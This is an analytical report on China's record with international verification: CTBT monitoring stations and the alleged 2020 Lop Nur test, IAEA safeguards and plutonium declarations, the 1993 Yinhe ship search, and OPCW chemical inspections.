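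Although inspections cannot begin, countries have built most of the monitoring network. The preparatory body for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna coordinates the network, and host countries own and operate the stations. China agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory that analyses radioactive samples.

Ten years after the treaty opened for signature, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the work was "progressing smoothly". But CTBTO's *China's Foreign Minister Wang Yi reaffirms commitment to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2013) acknowledged that in August 2013 none of China's stations was connected to the data centre in Vienna. By then about 85% of the worldwide network was in place and sending data. China had installed nearly all its stations, at a cost of about $11 million, so the lack of connections was not due to a failure to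 build them. The CTBTO said only that it had spent two years discussing "technical and other issues" with the Chinese authorities. The General Armament Department, a military body, managed China's side of the cooperation.

At that 2013 meeting, the two sides agreed that stations should begin sending data for testing, the first step towards certification. To be certified, a station must meet the technical requirements and send reliable data to Vienna. According to China's State Council Information Office, the first Chinese stations were certified in December 2016, two decades after China signed the treaty.

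| China's facilities, April 2026 | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Radionuclide stations, which sample the air | 3 | 3 |
| Primary seismic stations | 2 | 2 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 4 | 0, with certification begun at two |
| Infrasound stations, which detect very low-frequency sound | 2 | 1 |
| Radionuclide laboratory | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 6 |

The infrasound station at Kunming, installed in 2013, was certified only in August 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China is still choosing a site for the other infrasound station, in Beijing. The ministry also says that China has been the second-largest contributor to the organisation's budget since 2020 and has always paid in full and on time, so a lack of money has evidently not caused the delays.

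The network is one of the few arrangements that regularly give the United States security-related data from China. The data are less sensitive than a warhead total because they describe tremors, sounds and airborne particles rather than Chinese forces. Every country that has signed the treaty can receive them, and China gets data from stations in the United States in return. Even on these favourable terms, China took 20 years to complete the first certification.

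China has also helped prepare for inspections. It has taken part in negotiating the inspectors' operational manual and hosted a technical workshop in Yangzhou in 2013. It has also developed and supplied mobile equipment for detecting radioactive gases, which inspectors may use if they ever visit a Chinese test site.

China has not ratified the treaty. When the US Senate rejected it in 1999, Sha said Chinese ratification was "only a matter of time", The Independent reported. In China Daily in 2014, he complained that the United States had pressed China hard during the talks and then failed to lead on ratification. The complaint is fair, but China could have ratified without waiting for the United States.

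### The explosion alleged in June 2020

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had prepared for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT and had used underground cavities to hide its activities. By September American officials were describing the 2020 event as a 10-ton explosion, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

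Even a 10-ton explosion would break the rules China accepted, because in 1996 it agreed that the test ban treaty would prohibit nuclear weapon test explosions "without any threshold". During the talks, the Pentagon had pushed for an exemption for explosions of up to 500 tons, before President Clinton decided against it. The treaty is not in force, so a Chinese test would have violated China's declared moratorium and its duty as a signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but not a fully binding ban.

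The public evidence is one faint seismic record. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said in February that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nur test site, about 720 kilometres away. He thought it very unlikely to be anything but a single explosion. The CTBTO said the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Its network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that level, so it could not identify their cause with confidence from that data alone.

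A standard formula for explosions in hard rock relates magnitude, m, to yield in thousands of tons, Y:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

By this formula, a 10-ton explosion would have a magnitude of 2.95, and a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons. Scientists derived the formula from much larger tests, and differences in local rock could easily double or halve the estimate. The American figure of 10 tons is therefore compatible with the recorded magnitude, provided the surrounding rock absorbed the blast normally.

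A nuclear test is harder to detect if the device explodes in a large underground cavity. An explosion packed tightly into rock crushes and cracks it, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the gas expands before it reaches the walls and pushes on them more gently. The rock springs back instead of breaking, so the waves are much weaker. Specialists call this *decoupling*. In 1966 American scientists tested it by exploding a nuclear device with a yield of 380 tons of TNT in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 70.

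Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so a signal 70 times weaker has a magnitude about 1.85 lower. With that much muffling, a 10-ton explosion would have a magnitude of only about 1.1, and a distant station would probably miss it. An explosion muffled that much would need a yield of roughly 1,600 tons to register a magnitude of 2.75. The seismic record could therefore fit a small explosion with little muffling or a much larger one in a well-built cavity, but it does not fit a 10-ton explosion fully muffled by a cavity. American officials may have other intelligence that favours the smaller figure, but they have not published any.

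The cavity is easier to build when the yield is small. Fully muffling a 1,000-ton explosion in salt takes a cavity about 25 metres in radius. The radius varies with the cube root of the yield, so a 10-ton explosion would need a radius of about 5.4 metres. Hard rock is more difficult to excavate without leaving cracks that let gas escape.

The seismic record does not establish that the explosion was nuclear, whatever its yield. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, whereas an earthquake comes from rocks sliding past each other, so the two usually produce different seismic waves. Analysts need clear signals, preferably from several stations, to tell them apart. Even with clear signals, chemical and nuclear explosions look alike, and only radioactive traces can settle which occurred. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that analyses seismic data for signs of nuclear tests, could neither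 confirm nor rule out that the event was a nuclear test.

China denies the charge. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs stated in April that China had always kept to its moratorium and had "not engaged in any activity contrary to the provisions of the Treaty". Outsiders can test that denial no better than the accusation. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) concludes that the monitoring network can reliably detect all but the smallest nuclear test explosions, and the American allegation falls within that exception.

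The United States is trying to get better at detecting such tests. The US government set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn what a muffled nuclear test would look like (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

If the treaty had been in force in 2020, an inspection might have resolved the question, but the faint signal would have made it difficult to choose where to look. An error of two degrees in direction from the station in Kazakhstan would move the estimated location by 25 kilometres, while a circular inspection area of 1,000 square kilometres has a radius of about 18 kilometres. American satellite images of tunnels or construction, the kind of evidence China tried to exclude in 1996, could have narrowed the search. The United States would also have needed 30 council members to approve an inspection based on one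 weak signal and whatever intelligence it was willing to share.

### The proposed visits of 2026

On 1 May 2026, France, Britain and the United States proposed talks among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states on monitoring nuclear tests "of any yield". The aim was to find ways to show that each country was keeping to the ban on even the smallest nuclear explosions. These might or might not include visits to one another's sites.

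In October CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had been discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites for months. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), CNN's source said that China had raised the idea first and that the officials had discussed US Department of Energy laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Guancha, a Chinese news site, cited CNN as reporting that they had also discussed visits to test sites. The exchanges were informal and took place mainly around meetings of the five powers. Reuters could not verify the story. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for visits, which it could have been doing even if China suggested them first.

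On 9 October senior Chinese officials told Arms Control Today that CNN was wrong to report that they had proposed reciprocal visits. Their denial does not rule out that the visits were discussed. Beijing may not have wanted to seem to offer access while Washington was accusing it of cheating. On 8 October Yeaw had repeated the accusation at a public event in New York, in a presentation several diplomats called "confrontational". Yeaw also argued that the treaty's monitoring system could not verify a ban that covered explosions of every size.

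Laboratory visits would have a precedent in the exchanges that collapsed after the Cox Report in 1999. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that when the two countries began cooperating, China was a latecomer "eager to learn" and the United States was far ahead. China now has much more to protect, but it can also offer more in return. In March 2026 it showed diplomats from nearly 20 countries the retired 816 nuclear facility in Chongqing, which was much easier to open because the tour could not expose any current weapons work.

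A visit to a working laboratory would let scientists meet their counterparts, see their equipment and perhaps agree on methods for monitoring tests. But it would reveal almost nothing about what happened at Lop Nur in June 2020, because China's main weapons laboratories are in Sichuan, well over 1,500 kilometres from the test site.

A visit to Lop Nur would be more relevant, but it would come more than six years after the alleged explosion. The xenon would be gone. Argon-37, another gas that inspectors look for, has a half-life of 35 days, so it would have halved more than 60 times. A cavity and longer-lived radioactivity might remain underground, but visitors would need to know where to drill and get China's permission to do so. They would also have to distinguish any traces from those of the tests that China openly conducted there until 1996. A visit that found nothing would neither prove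 the American charge nor show that it was false.

Visits would be more useful for checking future activity. Seismometers close to the tunnels could detect explosions far too small to register in Kazakhstan. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each brought instruments to measure the yield of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

Visitors could also observe *subcritical experiments*, in which scientists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty allows these experiments, but the preparations can look like those for a banned test in satellite images. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, suggested letting other countries bring radiation detectors to confirm that no self-sustaining chain reaction had occurred. The detectors would have to do this without revealing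 how the weapon works. The United States would also have to accept the risk of revealing weapon design information, because it conducts subcritical experiments in Nevada.

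## Nuclear safeguards on China's civil facilities

China has accepted IAEA safeguards at some of its civil nuclear facilities since 1989 under its voluntary-offer agreement, though inspections of its test sites are still hypothetical.

### Why China had no duty to admit inspectors

The NPT requires countries that have renounced nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, so that inspectors can check they are keeping that promise. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have made no such promise, so the requirement does not apply to them. Other governments have complained about this since the 1960s, partly because inspections burden their nuclear industries but not those of the five. The five responded by volunteering some civil facilities for safeguards, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's annual report on nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation (2026). In 2025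 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, still called on the five to accept comprehensive safeguards.

China was the last of the five nuclear-weapon states to volunteer for safeguards. It joined the IAEA in 1984, and in September 1985 its delegate Zhou Ping announced that it would open "some of its civilian nuclear installations", but did not say which. The announcement surprised the IAEA's annual conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. China signed its safeguards agreement with the IAEA in September 1988, and it took effect a year later. China did not join the NPT until 1992.

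The agreement's preamble says China wanted to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and support the Agency's aims. It also records China's promises to require buyers of its nuclear exports to accept safeguards and to use its nuclear imports only for peaceful purposes. China probably also had a commercial reason to accept inspectors, because it was starting to buy and sell nuclear technology.

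### How the agreement works

China gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of civil facilities, and the Agency chooses which of them to safeguard. Under the French text of the agreement, the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989, INFCIRC/369), China then describes each chosen facility's location, capacity and layout, and how nuclear material moves through it. If China considers a design document especially sensitive, inspectors can read it in China without taking a copy. China must consent to each inspector the Agency assigns. If China's repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the matter goes to the Agency's Board of Governors.

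The main method is accounting. China reports what a selected facility holds at the start, then reports each month's changes within 30 days of the end of that month. The Agency can then compare what should be there with what is there:

expected stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures

difference = expected stock − measured stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 50 tonnes of uranium, receives 200 and ships 195. It should have 55 tonnes left. If a physical count finds 54.9, 100 kg is missing, and the inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain it. To verify the operator's records, they can make their own measurements, check samples and instruments, and use surveillance equipment.

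This data exchange, with its quantities, locations and deadlines, is similar in form to the kind China refuses for its nuclear forces. But the Agency may not share what it learns with any other government, and it needs China's agreement to publish even a summary.

China can also withdraw nuclear material from a selected facility, or remove the facility from its list. It must tell the Agency when it is doing so and report the quantity and composition of the material. It must give this notice in advance except in exceptional circumstances. Safeguards on the material then end, and inspectors no longer track it. Inspectors can detect China removing material without notice, but their task is not to establish that China has stopped making material for weapons. Either side can end the agreement with six months' notice if, after consultation, it decides that the agreement no longer serves its purpose.

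### Thirty facilities offered, two under safeguards

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country has offered 30 facilities for safeguards, including ordinary reactors, an enrichment plant, a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor and a production line for nuclear fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies safeguards at very few of them. In 2024 its annual report listed one power reactor and one enrichment plant in China. The 2019 list, which Hiroshima for Peace reproduces, also included a research reactor.

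The other nuclear-weapon states have similarly short lists. The table also shows when each brought into force an *Additional Protocol*, a supplementary agreement that can give inspectors access to more places.

| State | Facilities under IAEA safeguards, 2024 | Additional Protocol in force | Wider access for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | 2002 | None |
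| France | 1 fuel fabrication plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant | 2004 | Limited |
| United Kingdom | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage sites | 2004 | Limited |
| Russia | 1 storage site | 2007 | None |
| United States | 1 storage site | 2009 | Similar to that in non-nuclear-weapon states |

The Agency makes the selection, so the small number in China is not evidence of obstruction. China is allowed to have a nuclear weapons programme, so inspectors cannot uncover a forbidden one there, and the Agency has more reason to spend its money elsewhere. The preamble to China's agreement says that the Agency should spend no more on it than its limited purpose requires.

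The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out in nuclear-weapon states, but some of these states release their own figures. France reported 10 visits in 2024, which took 61 person-days, and Britain reported 37 inspections. France accepts more outside checking than its short list indicates, because European Union inspectors cover all its facilities with civil nuclear material.

The Agency can choose only from the facilities that China has put on the list. At the end of 2025 China had 59 power reactors in operation, nearly twice the total number of facilities, of all types, that it had offered. Unless some of the listed facilities contain several reactors, about half of China's power reactors or more must be missing from the list. The facility types that the ministry names also do not include reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, or fast reactors, which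 can produce more plutonium. France and Britain have both put reprocessing under IAEA safeguards.

The enrichment plant is the best evidence that China can tolerate foreign inspectors around sensitive technology. The same kind of equipment can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and governments guard the designs closely. China has also worked with the Agency on how to safeguard the new gas-cooled reactor, and it analyses samples for the Agency and hosts a joint training centre. This record suggests that Beijing does not object to inspection as such.

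Safeguards on China's civil nuclear facilities reveal little about inspection of its weapons. Nothing at a civil enrichment plant would help an attacker find a missile, and the agreement doesn't cover military facilities. The inspectors also don't enforce any limit on China. A clean report means only that the material stayed in peaceful use or that China withdrew it as the agreement allows. The inspections of China's chemical industry are a stronger test, because China cannot choose site by site which plants are open to inspection.

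### China's Additional Protocol

Ordinary safeguards focus on the nuclear material a government has declared, which is one reason inspectors missed so much in Iraq. The IAEA responded with a model Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that adopt it report on much more of their nuclear industry, including research, uranium mining and equipment manufacture. They also grant *complementary access*, which lets inspectors visit further locations at short notice to check that the government has hidden nothing.

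China signed its protocol on 31 December 1998 and brought it into force on 28 March 2002, according to the IAEA's legal records. It was the first nuclear-weapon state to bring one into force, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says.

It was easier for China to become the first nuclear-weapon state to bring an additional protocol into force because it promised less. According to a comparison by Hiroshima Prefecture, neither the Chinese nor the Russian protocol provides for complementary access. The US protocol has provisions similar to those in the protocols of non-nuclear-weapon states, although the United States can exclude activities on national security grounds.

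China gives the Agency information under its protocol. Britain's protocol, published by the UK government (2024), illustrates why the Agency wants such reports from a country that already has the bomb. It requires Britain to declare nuclear fuel cycle research that it carries out for, or with, a non-nuclear-weapon state, mainly to help the Agency find secret programmes in other countries. If a nuclear-weapon state reports sending equipment to a country that never declared receiving it, the Agency knows which country to question.

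China was sharing this sort of information before it had a protocol. In November 1991 it promised to report its trade in nuclear material, in a letter the IAEA circulated as *Notification to the Agency of exports and imports of nuclear material* (1991), and it made a further pledge in 1993. These reports make China's nuclear trade and its trading partners more transparent, but they would not help inspectors look for an undeclared plutonium plant inside China. An agreement to stop producing fissile material for weapons would need to give inspectors access to look for such plants, which China's protocol does not.

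### The end of the plutonium declarations

China once published a figure for its civil plutonium, which can be used in bombs. In 1997 it and eight other countries, including the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states, adopted guidelines on managing this material. Under the guidelines, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (INFCIRC/549), each government declares its holdings every year. The IAEA circulates the declarations to all its members but does not inspect the stocks to confirm them.

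China sent its last declaration of civil plutonium to the IAEA on 18 September 2017. In the covering note, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017), China called the reporting a "commitment under the Guidelines", although the guidelines are not a treaty. It declared 40.9 kg of separated civil plutonium at the end of 2016, up from 25.4 kg a year earlier, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2016 civilian plutonium reports submitted to IAEA* (2017). That would be enough for about ten warheads at 4 kg each. Britain held 133.5 tonnes at the time, France 81.7 tonnes and Russia 57.2 tonnes.

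China never submitted its next declaration, which would have covered its civilian plutonium at the end of 2017. The declaration was still missing in December 2019, according to a later update to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2017 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to IAEA* (2018). The United States, Britain and Russia had all reported their figures.

The missing figures matter because China was building fast reactors, which can produce weapon-grade plutonium. Ordinary power reactors produce plutonium too, but it stays inside intensely radioactive used fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it. It is also less suitable for weapons, because fuel that stays in a reactor for a long time builds up unwanted forms of plutonium. In a fast reactor, operators can surround the core with a blanket of uranium, which absorbs stray neutrons and turns partly into weapon-grade plutonium.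 If they reprocess the blanket separately from the core fuel, a weapons programme could use the plutonium directly.

China's two fast reactors in Fujian could therefore raise the maximum number of warheads it could build. In an estimate of potential rather than actual production, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, says China's civil plants could supply plutonium for about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s, if Beijing ignored the political risks. At 4 kg each, 200 warheads would take 800 kg a year, roughly 20 times the total stock China last declared. The two Fujian reactors could produce at most about 330 kg a year between them, by the estimate given earlier, so other plants would have to supply the rest.

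These plants have a civilian rationale, since fast reactors can in principle extract dozens of times more energy from the same uranium, and France, Japan and Russia have all built them. The Rising Powers Initiative considers the weapons risks of ordinary reactors manageable but worries that China's plutonium plans could support its weapons programme, and that China might later export the technology. Al Jazeera's *Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery* reported in 2021 that nobody outside China knew whether the Fujian reactors would have a military as well as a civilian role. The preface to an American study, published as New Paradigms Forum's *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile*, warns more strongly that the programme will give Beijing enormous additional quantities of usable plutonium, but acknowledges that the study cannot determine how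 large an arsenal China wants.

Annual declarations would make diversion harder to hide, though they would not settle whether it had happened. Suppose outsiders estimated from satellite images and fuel orders that China had separated 1,000 kg of plutonium in a year and put 800 kg into reactor fuel. Its stock should have risen by 200 kg. If China declared a rise of only 50 kg, it would have to explain what had happened to the other 150 kg, which is enough for about 37 warheads. The outside estimates might be too rough to prove anything, and China could publish a false figure that matched them. But it would have to keep its figures consistent every year while foreign analysts learned more about its plants.

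Beijing has offered little explanation. The safeguards section of the Foreign Ministry's 2026 report to the NPT's members does not mention the declarations. The closest China has come to explaining is its general doctrine that nuclear transparency is voluntary and depends on national conditions. That would explain why China thinks it may stop making them, but not the timing.

China has asked for closer scrutiny of other countries' nuclear material. In *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China*, Shen (2026) urged the NPT review conference to take seriously the gap between how much sensitive material Japan produces and how much it uses. Outsiders can discuss that gap in detail partly because Japan publishes its holdings, which at the end of 2016 were 9.9 tonnes at home and 37.1 tonnes abroad. China also objects to American and British plans to supply Australia with nuclear-powered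 submarines, saying current safeguards cannot ensure that the fuel stays out of weapons. Critics of the Fujian reactors have much the same worry about China. China can reply that Japan and Australia, unlike China, have promised not to build nuclear weapons. That legal distinction is sound, but it does not make China's civil plutonium less useful for bombs.

China reported its plutonium stock while it was tiny and stopped as it prepared to produce much more, which suggests that it stopped because the numbers were about to become important. Worsening relations with Washington or a decision within the bureaucracy could also have played a part, and no public evidence rules these out. But China kept its safeguards agreement in force throughout, so it was not abandoning nuclear transparency in general. It stopped telling every government how much plutonium it had, but continued to send an international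 agency confidential data about facilities that China itself had chosen.

Trade may also help explain why the safeguards agreement survived. Foreign suppliers often require safeguards on what they sell, and INFCIRC/369 lets China meet such requirements through the IAEA. China can even place an equivalent quantity of similar material under safeguards instead of the imported material. *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Nikitin and Kerr, 2015) reports that, under the 30-year agreement that took effect that year, China may reprocess nuclear material subject to American supply conditions only at safeguarded facilities. To recycle that fuel, China will have to open a reprocessing plant to the IAEA, but it can avoid doing so by reprocessing only fuel that carries no such conditions.

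## Chemical weapons inspections and the search of the Yinhe

China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and the convention took effect in 1997. By joining, China gave up any choice over which of its chemical plants are open to inspection. After China signed, but before the convention's inspectors existed, American pressure led to a search of a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, for chemicals it was not carrying.

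### A ship bound for Iran

In the summer of 1993, US intelligence learned that Iran had placed a large order with China for chemical weapon ingredients, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. In July, US intelligence concluded that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was carrying two of them to Iran: thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, used to make mustard gas and nerve agents.

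John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, describes what followed in an interview published as *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst 2018). American officials first asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether it would be illegal to export such a chemical. An official, who Tkacik believes was Sha Zukang, later China's negotiator on the nuclear test ban, answered that selling it to Iran would be illegal. Washington waited until the ship had left Chinese ports to make its accusation, because the CIA feared that China would remove the evidence.

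China denied the charge and in early August made the dispute public. Secretary of State Warren Christopher said the United States had "reliable information" and was determined to inspect the ship, according to The Independent's *US cargo threat*. American warships followed the Yinhe. The United Arab Emirates, under American pressure, refused to let it unload at Dubai, as Richards (1993) reported in *US thwarts 'suspicious' cargo ship*. The ship spent more than three weeks in international waters.

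Tkacik recalls China objecting that the Yinhe was sovereign and that Beijing had already given its word. But The Independent reported that China also offered to let the cargo be checked at Dubai, so it did not refuse every kind of search.

The search began on 28 August in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi officials led it, with Chinese officials and American experts present. The Americans went straight to the container their intelligence had identified and found toys and ballpoint pens. The searchers then went through the rest of the ship's 600 or so containers and found neither chemical.

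The State Department admitted on 4 September that the suspected chemicals were not aboard the Yinhe. It called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. China demanded a public apology and about $13 million. Washington refused to pay, saying it had warned Beijing before the search that it would accept no financial liability.

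Nobody has explained publicly why the intelligence was wrong. Some American officials insisted that the chemicals had been aboard and that the crew had unloaded or dumped them. Tkacik thought the container might have missed the ship, or that China might have planted the story to embarrass Washington, though no evidence of this has emerged. Di Hua, a researcher at Stanford, argued that the chemicals were on the original manifest but that Chinese customs restricted them. If so, the American tip had some basis, and China was still telling the truth about the cargo.

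### What Beijing made of it

After the search found nothing, China quickly used the result to cast doubt on other American intelligence. Washington had just imposed sanctions over an alleged sale of missile parts to Pakistan, and Chinese officials argued that if the United States was wrong about the Yinhe, it could be wrong about the sale too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. An official magazine said the affair was not isolated but reflected the fixed attitudes of some Americans, the South China Morning Post reported in *Washington told to learn from Yinhe*.

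The Yinhe was also the obvious example of the false American intelligence that China complained about during the test ban talks. Tkacik said in 2001 that Chinese officials had been citing the ship ever since to dismiss American claims. Chinese media say the United States cut off the Yinhe's satellite navigation, and give this as one reason China built its own system, BeiDou. The scholars Joseph Cheng and Ngok King-lun argue that memories of the affair influenced China's reaction to the 2001 collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan.

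The affair shows the risk of treating one government's intelligence as proof. It is a poor argument against inspection, because the search cleared China. But the search did not clear Chinese exporters in general. In May 1997 Washington imposed sanctions on eight Chinese firms and individuals for selling Iran chemical ingredients and equipment, though it said it had no evidence that the Chinese government was involved. Beijing also called those sanctions groundless.

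### Declarations and routine inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for its 193 members, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply. Eight countries declared stockpiles. The last remaining stockpile was in the United States, and the OPCW verified its destruction in July 2023.

Destroying stockpiles isn't enough, because factories that make ink, pesticides or plastics can use the same chemicals as a weapons programme. Members therefore declare their relevant plants every year, including what they made and what they expect to make. The convention sorts the most dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and also covers thousands of plants that make other organic chemicals. Figures from the OPCW (2025) show how often inspectors visit each type:

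| Type of plant | Open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 | Average gap at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (such as sarin and mustard gas) | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 (such as thiodiglycol) | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 (such as thionyl chloride) | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

The OPCW chooses the Schedule 3 and other plants partly at random. Schedule 2 plants get at least two days' notice, and the less sensitive plants get at least five. The visit opens with a briefing prepared by the plant's own staff, according to guidance from BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that helps American companies comply. The inspectors then tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs that it is making Schedule 1 chemicals. They have up to four days at a Schedule 2 plant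 but only one at most others. Inspectors took and analysed samples in only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024.

Members also report their trade in scheduled chemicals, so a cargo like the one alleged on the Yinhe should now appear in both the exporter's and the importer's records. But in 2023 the two records disagreed for 567 (70%) of the 807 transfers large enough to require a declaration, so a mismatch is weak evidence of smuggling.

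### Challenge inspections and managed access

Routine inspections cover only the plants that governments declare. To help find hidden ones, the convention lets any member request a *challenge inspection* of any place under another member's jurisdiction or control, civilian or military. That would probably include a Chinese ship at sea.

The accused country cannot refuse an inspection, which goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council (three-quarters) vote within 12 hours to stop it. The test ban treaty, by contrast, requires 30 votes out of 51 to start one. The accused country may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It then has at most 108 hours to let them into the suspected site, where they can work for up to 84 hours. If the request turns out to be abusive, the council must consider whether the accuser should bear some of the cost, which is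 roughly the remedy China wanted after the Yinhe search.

The convention protects unrelated secrets through managed access, as the test ban treaty does. The host and the inspectors negotiate how much the inspectors will see. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their residues. A company could let inspectors test its pipes for traces of mustard gas without revealing the composition of a valuable catalyst.

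The host may also ask the inspectors to pick a limited number of buildings at random. Suppose a site has 20 identical-looking buildings and one contains a banned production line. Inspectors have a 25% chance of picking that building if they may enter five, and a 50% chance if they may enter ten. The host keeps them out of most of its buildings, but it cannot know in advance which ones they will choose.

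As under the test ban treaty, a host that denies full access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the inspectors in another way. The host and the inspectors may disagree about what is reasonable, and a host could use up much of the 84 hours negotiating. No member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024, so no one knows how well the rules would work against a determined cheat.

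### China's objections and its declared past

In 1987, China called for international verification of a chemical weapons ban, but wanted the verification to protect the industry's commercial and technical secrets, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012). In 1989 and 1990, China said the United States and the Soviet Union bore a "special responsibility" because they had the largest chemical arsenals. It still makes the same argument about nuclear weapons.

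China's main complaint about the final draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention was that inspections would cover too much of industry. Hou Zhitong, the Chinese negotiator, said in August 1992 that "an extremely large number of chemical facilities" with no connection to weapons would face declaration and inspection for no good reason. He called the inclusion of facilities for "space chemistry" totally unreasonable. China signed anyway, but its foreign minister, Qian Qichen, said at the ceremony that the convention had "drawbacks, especially concerning verification".

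In 1989 China said that it neither possessed nor produced chemical weapons, but it did not say whether it had done so in the past. In 1996 the Pentagon said that China had funded a chemical weapons programme since the 1950s and had produced a wide variety of agents. After the convention took effect, China declared that it had once had a small programme and had already dismantled it. Fourteen countries, including China, declared a total of 97 former production facilities, and the OPCW has since certified that all of them were destroyed or converted to permitted uses. China thus gave an account of a past weapons programme under the convention, which it has not done under any nuclear treaty.

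### What the 701 inspections consist of

China's State Council Information Office says the country had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other member, and that 508 of these were at civilian industrial sites. The yearbook of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, supports the industrial figure, recording that the OPCW marked its 500th industry inspection in China during 2024.

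The other 193 are harder to confirm. In *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 621 inspections by April 2023, including 475 of industry and 146 of chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. Inspections outside industry therefore rose by 47, from 146 to 193, by the end of 2024. The OPCW reports 13 inspections of abandoned weapons in China in 2024, so the other 34 would have had to take place in the last nine months of 2023. Either those months were exceptionally busy or the later total includes other kinds of visit.

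Inspections of abandoned weapons reveal little about how willing China is to be checked, because they mainly check Japan. The convention requires Japan to destroy the weapons and pay for it. By the end of 2024 Japan had destroyed 118,620 of the roughly 153,700 items found and missed four deadlines. In March 2026 China's delegate Shen Bo called for stronger OPCW monitoring to make sure Japan finishes destroying the weapons (Shen 2026, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*).

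The industrial inspections are more relevant, but their number mostly reflects the size of China's chemical industry, the largest in the world. In 2023 China had 1,390 plant sites open to inspection, about 28% of the global total, but it received only about 10% of industry inspections. It had 84 between the start of 2018 and April 2023, while the OPCW carried out 804 worldwide in 2018 to 2022 alone. A plant elsewhere was therefore over three times as likely to be inspected as one in China.

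The pandemic explains part of the gap, since China received only 15 industry inspections in 2022. But in 2016, well before the pandemic, it received just 28 of 241, or 12%. A rule in the convention limits how many inspections one country can receive each year at Schedule 3 and other ordinary plants:

annual limit = 3 + 5% of declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower

With 1,390 sites, the percentage alone would allow more than 70 inspections a year, but the ceiling limits China to 20. In 2016 it received 20 inspections of this kind, plus eight at Schedule 2 plants. China receives the most inspections of any country because its industry is so large, but the ceiling means that any one ordinary plant is unlikely to be inspected.

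China does not want that chance to rise much. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks that reforms place no extra burden on industry and that the OPCW distribute inspections evenly among regions. Britain wants to restore the pre-pandemic total of 241 inspections a year, according to its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

### Why China accepted the inspectors

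The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the same duty to have no chemical weapons, so China did not have to accept a permanent disadvantage. That seems to have mattered more to China than who disarmed first, since it began admitting inspectors in 1997, 26 years before the United States finished destroying its stockpile. No treaty commits the United States to eliminate its nuclear weapons or even to reduce them to China's level, and Beijing still insists that the largest nuclear powers cut first.

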